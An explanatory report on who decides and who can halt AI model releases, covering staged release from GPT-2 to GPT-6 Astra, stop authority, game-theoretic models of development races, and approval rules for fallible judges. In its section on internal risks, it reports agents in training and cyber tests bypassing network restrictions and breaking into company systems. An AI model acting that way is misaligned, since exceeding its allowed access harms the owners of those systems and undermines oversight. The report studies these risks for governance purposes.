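# Speed and Safety Review in AI Development: Who Decides on a Release and Who Can Stop It

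## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A release decision determines whether, how and on what conditions people may use an AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of these decisions themselves. They differ in how freely their teams can start and ship work, what checks a model has to pass before customers can use it, and who can hold it back.

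Three questions follow: whether work goes faster but gets less safety review when many people steer it independently, what developers require of a model before they release it, and who can halt a release. Formal models can show which incentives would push even a careful developer to skimp on safety, but their results depend on their assumptions. Experiments and measurements can test whether faster work comes with less thorough checks. Insiders can describe how decisions were made in practice, but they see only part of a company. Written rules and charters show what a company has promised and who holds legal power, and past failures and delays show whether those promises and powers held up under pressure.

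### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, went through the usual stages, and someone could have stopped the release at each one.

The developer first trains the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips, called GPUs, to train Astra, its largest run so far, and gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Whoever allots that hardware can refuse to start a run, and whoever directs the run can pause it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models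 it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments.

Testing overlaps with training. Large developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach such a level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow the model's development until the safeguards were ready and told the US administration that it planned to delay the release. By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many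 well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A finding like that does not stop a release by itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers use thresholds as tripwires that mean "do not release" or "stop development". Others use them as steps that each call for more safeguards, after which the release may go ahead.

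The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model, often well before any customer does. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment means that the model does what its developers intend, and "blocking" means that staff cannot use the model until it has passed. The evaluation is therefore a release gate, a point a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone approves. Anthropic introduced a similar gate for its model Claude Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic let the model act more widely inside the company as an agent, carrying out chains of steps on its own.

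The developer then gives a few outsiders access and adds more users as evidence comes in, which is called staged release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group of organisations, which it declined to name, and said it would widen access once it was confident in the model's calibration. Stopping a release at this stage means refusing to add users or removing access from those who already have it.

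After a general release, whether a company can still stop a model depends on how users get access to it. The company can restrict or switch off a model that users reach through its servers, but if it publishes the weights (open weights), anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

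Developers face the release decision again when they update a model, because a new version or a new tool can change what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues describe good practice as a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If it is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, halts deployment or recalls the model. A hold is a decision to delay, restrict or cancel at any of these stages.

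### Two senses of "decentralised"

People use "decentralised development" for two arrangements that have different causes and remedies. In the first, teams inside a single company decide for themselves what to build and release. In the second, many companies make these decisions independently of each other, however tightly each controls its own staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions in August 2026, and neither needed the other's consent or could have compelled it. OpenAI slowed down over Astra, while Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the split might put the two companies on different release timelines as both prepared to go public.

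Coordinated review, the opposite of both arrangements, is a safety assessment that several teams or companies must go through under common rules before they proceed. A chief executive can order one within a company, but a review across companies requires an agreement or a law. Evidence that loosely run teams skip checks would therefore be of little use for judging rivalry between companies, and a company that centralised all its decisions would still face competitors that had not done so.

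### Advising, objecting and stopping

Many people take part in a release decision without being able to prevent the release. Researchers run the tests and report the results, outside evaluators look for flaws, and safety staff may object in writing. Stop authority is the power to halt training, internal deployment or release. Boards of directors, shareholders and governments may hold it in law, and an executive may hold it day to day.

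In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask laboratories who can stop a system, and they do not count anyone who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. They say that at most laboratories today, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. They contrast this with rocket launches and the Toyota production line, where a person can stop the process without first winning an argument. One station's "no-go" holds a launch countdown, and any Toyota line worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, with nobody allowed to punish them for it.

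They also hold that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". That is a demanding standard, since a company might have an effective stop authority and never need to use it. They allow for this by accepting a test under independent observation, and they care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about the number of stops. Their case rests largely on governance theory and on fifty mechanisms from older fields. It is more useful for working out what to ask AI companies than for establishing how those companies behave.

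An auditor who gets early access to a model from its developer may not feel free to criticize the model, for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Such a board would make auditors' advice more independent, but the developer would still decide whether to act on it.

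### What a gate at public release misses

By the time a model reaches customers, its developers have already made most of the choices that shaped it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Their examples of earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

A model can also do damage before anyone releases it. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, add that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until July. A review limited to what customers receive would not have covered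 any of this. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Regulators still mostly watch the late stage. Legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and internal use gives governments and the public no comparable signal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, acknowledged a significant lack of information about how companies organise internal deployment. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that far less was still known about internal deployment decisions than about public releases, and they cited researchers who suspected that companies might largely lack internal rules for them.

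That suspicion now looks partly out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies say they have put gates before internal use. But it is unclear how much those gates catch. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview highlights "rare, highly-capable reckless actions", and a 24-hour review could miss rare behaviour.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Until 2019 AI researchers normally published what they built, and their colleagues expected them to. On 14 February that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a technical paper and a version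 of the model less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The main source on how OpenAI reached that decision is *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that almost all release decisions at the company grew out of many people there playing with a new system. During 2018 staff tried GPT-2 on one another, wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text", and grew more worried as the samples improved. Some urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections. Staff also wanted to change the field's habits while the stakes were still low. They were also influenced by a Google blog post in January 2019, which suggested that others would soon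 have similar models. On this account the process was informal and bottom-up, and it led to more caution than was customary in the field. This is one insider's recollection of one case, but it counts against assuming that loose organisation leads to haste.

In May OpenAI gave its approach the name "staged release". The stages went by size:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the model released |
|---|---|
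| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Anyone could download each GPT-2 model as it came out, while four research partners studied the larger ones before release. The full GPT-2 came out nearly nine months after the announcement, on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. Astra's release stages instead differed by who got access.

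OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model produced some evidence. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to publish the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also saw no strong evidence of misuse, but that finding is weaker than it seems. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company monitored public forums, and they concede that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. The full model was also still unreleased during this period, so the finding doesn't show what an immediate release would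 have done.

University researchers in the field mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, listed their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy makes sense for physically destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as Photoshop did. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

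The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI withheld GPT-2 but left open whether withholding it was right. It pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists but not academics access to the full model, had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of an analysis, and had set no release date. The group also doubted that a single organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively. These objections have held up better than the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, and OpenAI answered some of them in May, when it announced further release stages and began sharing the larger models with partners.

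Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision not to release the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He feared that the model would let anyone fake popular support for a cause online, and he thought a case with modest stakes was the right place to practise for harder ones. He also expected somebody to post a copy online within months.

He was roughly right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that specialised in news articles. The team did not release the largest version publicly, but it published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the copy. A group at Brown University did publish its version,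 partly to prove that it could be done.

Shevlane calls the outcome of GPT-2's staged release a partial success. He estimates that without it, a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model about four to seven months sooner. He attributes the difficulty to the structure of the field. Copying GPT-2 cost between 25,000 and 50,000 dollars in computing, hundreds of organisations were publishing research, and university departments had little power to stop their own people from releasing a model. Far fewer organisations could copy a model trained on 100,000 GPUs. That ought to make agreement among them easier, but each also has more to lose by waiting while the others go ahead.

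## Models of developers racing each other

Economists and game theorists have built formal models of developers competing to reach powerful AI first. The models treat each company as a single developer, so they apply to decentralised development across companies, not to how freely teams work inside one. Most assume that a developer that hurries keeps the whole advantage of being early, while others bear part of the added danger.

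### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of such a race. Each of n developers has an ability at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each developer chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

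Suppose no developer knows anyone's ability, including its own. A developer that lowers its safety level s by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n developers, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. More developers raise the risk because each expects to win less often and so loses less by cutting safety.

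Knowing more usually makes things worse. When everyone can see everyone's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second developer divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
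| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If developers know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, extra developers lower the risk. Only weak developers cut corners then, and they seldom win against many competitors. When enmity is low and cutting corners decides the race, it can be safer for developers to know everyone's ability than only their own.

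*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) turned the race into a game of many rounds. Researchers have since also run the game with human players. In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe play costs c and moves at speed 1. Unsafe play avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, v, so it finishes a race of W rounds in W/v rounds. The developers split a benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. An Unsafe developer loses everything with probability p, and it earns nothing in any round in which it gets caught. With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, two Safe developers earn 1 each per round. If one plays Unsafe and doesn't get caught, it earns 2.4 and the Safe developer earns 0.6.

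Developers then copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p. Developers as a group do better playing Safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, because universal Unsafe play brings the prize sooner by a factor of v but loses it with probability p. Safe play spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because an Unsafe developer takes the whole prize whenever it meets a Safe one. At v = 1.5 the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would gain if everyone played Safe, but imitation moves them towards Unsafe play. Above 78 percent, Safe play spreads without any rule. The group does better with Unsafe play if the risk is below 33 percent. As the number of developers grows beyond two, the upper threshold rises until Safe play doesn't spread by itself at any level of risk.

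The cost c appears in neither threshold because a large enough prize makes it negligible. The cost matters when the prize is far off, and developers can then be more careful than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. That advice depends on their measure of welfare, which is the average benefit to the developers in the race and leaves out anyone else an accident might hurt.

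### How much of the speed comes from the contest

These two models show the direction of competition's effect, but not its size. In November 2026, Gan tried to estimate the size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, which get 50, 5 and 45 percent at full speed.

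Computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does with it, and better models speed up research. Progress therefore accelerates. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months.

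The danger at each moment, which Gan calls the hazard, follows this formula:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability. h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use at all, and k(F) × speed is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

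A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer exposed to danger at that level. Under a single rule that set the pace for everyone, companies would accept a month's delay if it lowered H by at least 0.0025, which matches what they lose by waiting a month for their profits. Racing companies would accept the delay only if it lowered H by at least 0.083, about 33 times as much.

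Most of the difference comes from competition between the companies. They are racing for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55 percent of the time instead of a third. This advantage adds 0.075 to what a racing company demands, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from it, because one of the companies wins the prize at any pace. Shared risk adds another 0.005. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it asks for three times the reduction that a common rule would require. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

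| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the companies still reach their goal because their computing power keeps doubling. The rule is set to maximise the companies' joint profits, without considering customers or losses to outsiders, so even purely selfish companies would want it if it bound them all. But most of the benefit depends on a delay of several years. A rule that could delay them for only one year would leave the risk at 47 percent.

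The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each company first counts all the danger its own research adds, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. Neither the contest nor the undercounting of danger would alone make companies race this fast, because counting only a third of the danger triples the weight of every private reward for speed relative to that danger.

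Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and adjusted the strength of the contest to match. The racing row in the table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent.

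The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of contest then reproduces the 50 percent research share. The companies still race in both cases. With a nine-month takeoff period and the contest at its usual strength, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and shared risk push the research share above 50 percent even without a contest.

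That second failure matters because Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. If those estimates were the right inputs, the companies would still race, but the contest between them would no longer explain why. Gan replies that the chance of catastrophe given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That seems right, but nobody knows how much higher.

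### One company's restraint, and an agreement on audits

Suppose that only one of the three companies adopts the pace set by the common rule. Its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, because they now have one fewer serious competitor, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. The restrained company has removed only the danger from its own models, and a catastrophe at either of the others would ruin it too. If one company instead makes a milder cut, to 10 percent research, it achieves 30 percent of what a common rule at that level would. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

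Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company in the model has as much reason to race as before. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing companies would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. A common rule on speed, with the same share of computing power for safety research, would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the companies would race faster and cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

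This probably overstates how far the companies would go. With 75 percent of their computing power in capability research and 25 percent in safety, they would have none left to serve customers. The model allows this because their payoff excludes revenue from customers. Gan also does not model how well the audits would work. Audits in the model can only add to safety effort, whereas an auditor with stop authority could slow a company down directly.

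### Whether fewer companies would be safer

In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The risk rises because each new company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each takes into account. These figures assume that extra companies don't add danger if all keep the same pace. If each company brings its own danger, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

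Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each new firm in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas here all firms share a fixed pool of resources. As the number of firms grows, they spend more of the pool on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

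Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose on average by reaching AGI. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources and ways to bind firms to their promises can help in some environments.

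In all four models, more competitors usually mean more danger. This agreement is weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be, because each model is built on the assumption that going faster is more dangerous.

### When two companies pause together

A company in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it. Real companies watch each other and react, which can make restraint last. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety advances on its own at a speed g, which is below that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at rate β as its rival's models improve.

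The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous a race would be if it started from a safe position. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, because even slowing down together is worth less to them than racing together. If it is above (1 − g)α, "pacing" is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what the other company does is not. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety waits for its rival to catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety does. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

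In the middle range, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That loss of less than 2 percent is enough to keep the race going. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or the companies are more patient.

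*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that even a very large risk of catastrophe deters nobody. In its model, the risk enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the risk does matter, because one company's slowdown can lead the other to slow down too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and ends the danger, which comes only from pushing the technology further. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the two never go past a definite point, though they go at least as far as a monopolist would. At that point, each company would want to stop if its rival did, so each knows that its own stop would end the race. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, each may carry on because its rival would not respond in time. In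 some equilibria, neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

### What rivals should know about each other

The models differ on whether developers should reveal more to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals' progress usually increases the danger, because a developer that knows a rival is close cuts corners on safety. The developers in this model choose only once, so they can't use what they know to respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

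Openness starts to help once companies can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can hide their internal models for a time L before deploying them. A company that breaks from pacing can build up a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, companies keep pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten this delay. This is a reason to review internal deployment even when the models do no damage inside the company, because a company that can see its rival's models has less to fear from slowing down.

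Faster detection is not always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that doubt whether their rival is rational enough ever to stop. Faster detection can then tempt each company to wait until the other has stopped, and an equilibrium in which both stop early disappears.

In Gan's model, companies would stop racing if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance that frontier for everyone. With three companies, each would be responsible for a third of the extra speed and a third of the extra danger, so it would weigh speed against danger just as the industry as a whole would. The companies would then slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to.

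Gan calls this open source, but it requires much more than open weights, because a company that publishes one model's weights while working privately on the next still has a head start. Gan notes that real releases fall short in three ways. Companies publish after a delay, which restores part of the race. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Finally, foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can read what the companies publish.

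The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control over a misaligned AI, so the result leaves out harm from the misuse of published work, which OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why secrecy rewards speed than for arguing that everything should be published.

### What the models take for granted

The early models assume that safety precautions slow developers down. Precautions directly lower a developer's score in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and take both money and time in Han and colleagues' model. Neither group measured the trade-off, and Han and colleagues turned to a model because data on the race were hard to get. Critics of racing share a version of the assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the premise that racing raises risk. It disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and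 argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Some safety work takes time, as OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 did. Other precautions may make an AI system more reliable and easier to sell, so a company would take them without any rule. The newer models of racing depend less on a trade-off between safety and speed. In Gan's model, companies can move computing power from serving customers to safety research, and the danger comes from reaching each level too soon. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed rate, at no cost to either company. Evidence that safety tests barely delay a release would weaken the early models more than the recent ones.

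Delay reduces risk only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime. Gan shows that if safety research taught nothing, each extra month would only add exposure, and not even a common rule would slow the companies down. The baseline is fairly optimistic about this learning, since it assumes that half of it needs no dedicated computing power and that safety research is as productive with weak models as with strong ones. If researchers can learn to control dangerous models only by studying them, an early pause achieves less.

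Delay also reduces risk less if the danger comes from existing models. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a company that pauses while it is ahead of safety remains exposed until safety catches up, whereas *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops. The difference matters for release decisions because halting training would be enough under the second assumption, but under the first a company might also have to restrict the models it already uses.

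All these models also treat each company as a single decision-maker, which does not fit how OpenAI decided on GPT-2. A safety team might take more of the danger into account than its company does, and a product team that wants to launch might take less, much as each company in Gan's model takes less into account than the industry does. Because the models leave out such teams, they can't show whether decentralised work inside a company makes it more or less careful. That depends partly on who must agree to a release and what each of them knows.

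## Models of how many people must approve a release

A company may let any one of its teams release a model, or it may require several people to agree. The choice matters even if everyone is honest and wants the same thing, because people approve some harmful models and block some safe ones by mistake.

### One approval, several or all

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging fallible judges. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead as soon as any one judge approves it. In a "hierarchy", each level passes up only the projects it approves, so a project needs every level's approval. Their early work compared organisations of two judges. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to any number of judges and added committees.

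Suppose each of n judges approves a model with probability p, independently of the others. If all n must approve, the chance of release is pⁿ. If one approval is enough, the model stays unreleased only when every judge rejects it, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If at least k approvals are needed, the chance of release is the sum of the chances of exactly j approvals, for j from k to n. The chance of exactly j approvals is the number of ways to pick j judges from n, times pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

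Take five judges who each approve a harmful model with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.9:

| Approvals needed | Harmful model gets out | Safe model gets out | Best rule if a wrong release costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% | under 1/729 of a wrong block |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% | 1/729 to 1/9 of a wrong block |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 1/9 to 9 times a wrong block |
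| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% | 9 to 729 times a wrong block |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% | over 729 times a wrong block |

The last column follows from a condition that Sah and Stiglitz derive, and it assumes that half of the models under review are harmful. Requiring a fourth approval changes the outcome only when exactly three judges approve, which happens with 7.3 percent of safe models and 0.81 percent of harmful ones. The fourth approval therefore blocks nine more safe models for each additional harmful one. If only one model in a hundred is harmful, a wrong release has to be 891 times as bad as a wrong block to justify requiring it. Unanimity therefore makes sense when a release could be catastrophic, but a majority is suitable for ordinary flaws.

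Strict approval can still be quick. In a five-level hierarchy, a safe model goes through 4.1 reviews on average, one after another. A committee whose five members must all agree makes the same errors, but its members can review the model at the same time. The committee does more work in total, because all five members review even a model that the first judge would have rejected. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that committees cause the least delay and hierarchies the most.

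### The unilateralist's curse

Companies that release models independently also form a polyarchy, since one company's release is enough to make a capability public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such groups act too often even if every member cares only about the common good. Competition gives companies another motive to release.

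In their model, each of N actors can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's true value with a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The step happens if even the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone takes the harmful step 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five.

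Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to AI. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide whether a model is released. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence. If all 72 could build the same harmful model, and each had a 1 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one would release it would be just over half. Far fewer organisations can build the most capable models today, but each one that catches up adds another chance of error.

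GPT-2 is a partial example. Some people who replicated it did not publish their copies, but a group at Brown University did, which was enough to make a copy public. It is unclear whether the release did any harm.

A company's approval rule also affects the chance that any company releases a harmful model. Suppose five companies can build the harmful model, and each requires three of its five judges to approve a release. The chance that at least one company releases it is then 4 percent. If one company instead lets any single judge approve a release, the chance rises to 43 percent, even though the other four still require three approvals.

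### Remedies for the curse, and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do that.

The actors can pool their data and reasoning, but this may take a lot of work, the information may be dangerous to share, and they may still disagree afterwards. An actor can also correct its own estimate by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 with two actors, or above 1 with four. This correction requires no communication, but each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how often they are wrong.

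Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. A majority vote helps because it follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. Letting one person decide would also remove the bias, even if that person were chosen by height, but it wouldn't remove that person's mistakes. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

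Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge problems with votes in general that would also apply to a vote among AI developers. If only those able to make the release can vote, the vote excludes everyone who stopped developing that ability because they thought it dangerous, as well as the people who would bear the consequences. A developer that plans to ignore an unfavourable result can still influence the others. National laws can bind the companies in one country, but the most permissive country may then decide for the rest.

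A wider objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Oskar Schindler, and argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that older societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independent action.

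One commenter on the post objects that Ellsberg and his colleagues disagreed about values, whereas the model assumes that everyone shares a goal. This difference weakens Ellsberg as a counterexample, but the assumption also limits the model. AI companies differ in both their values and their predictions, and pooling evidence won't settle a disagreement about values.

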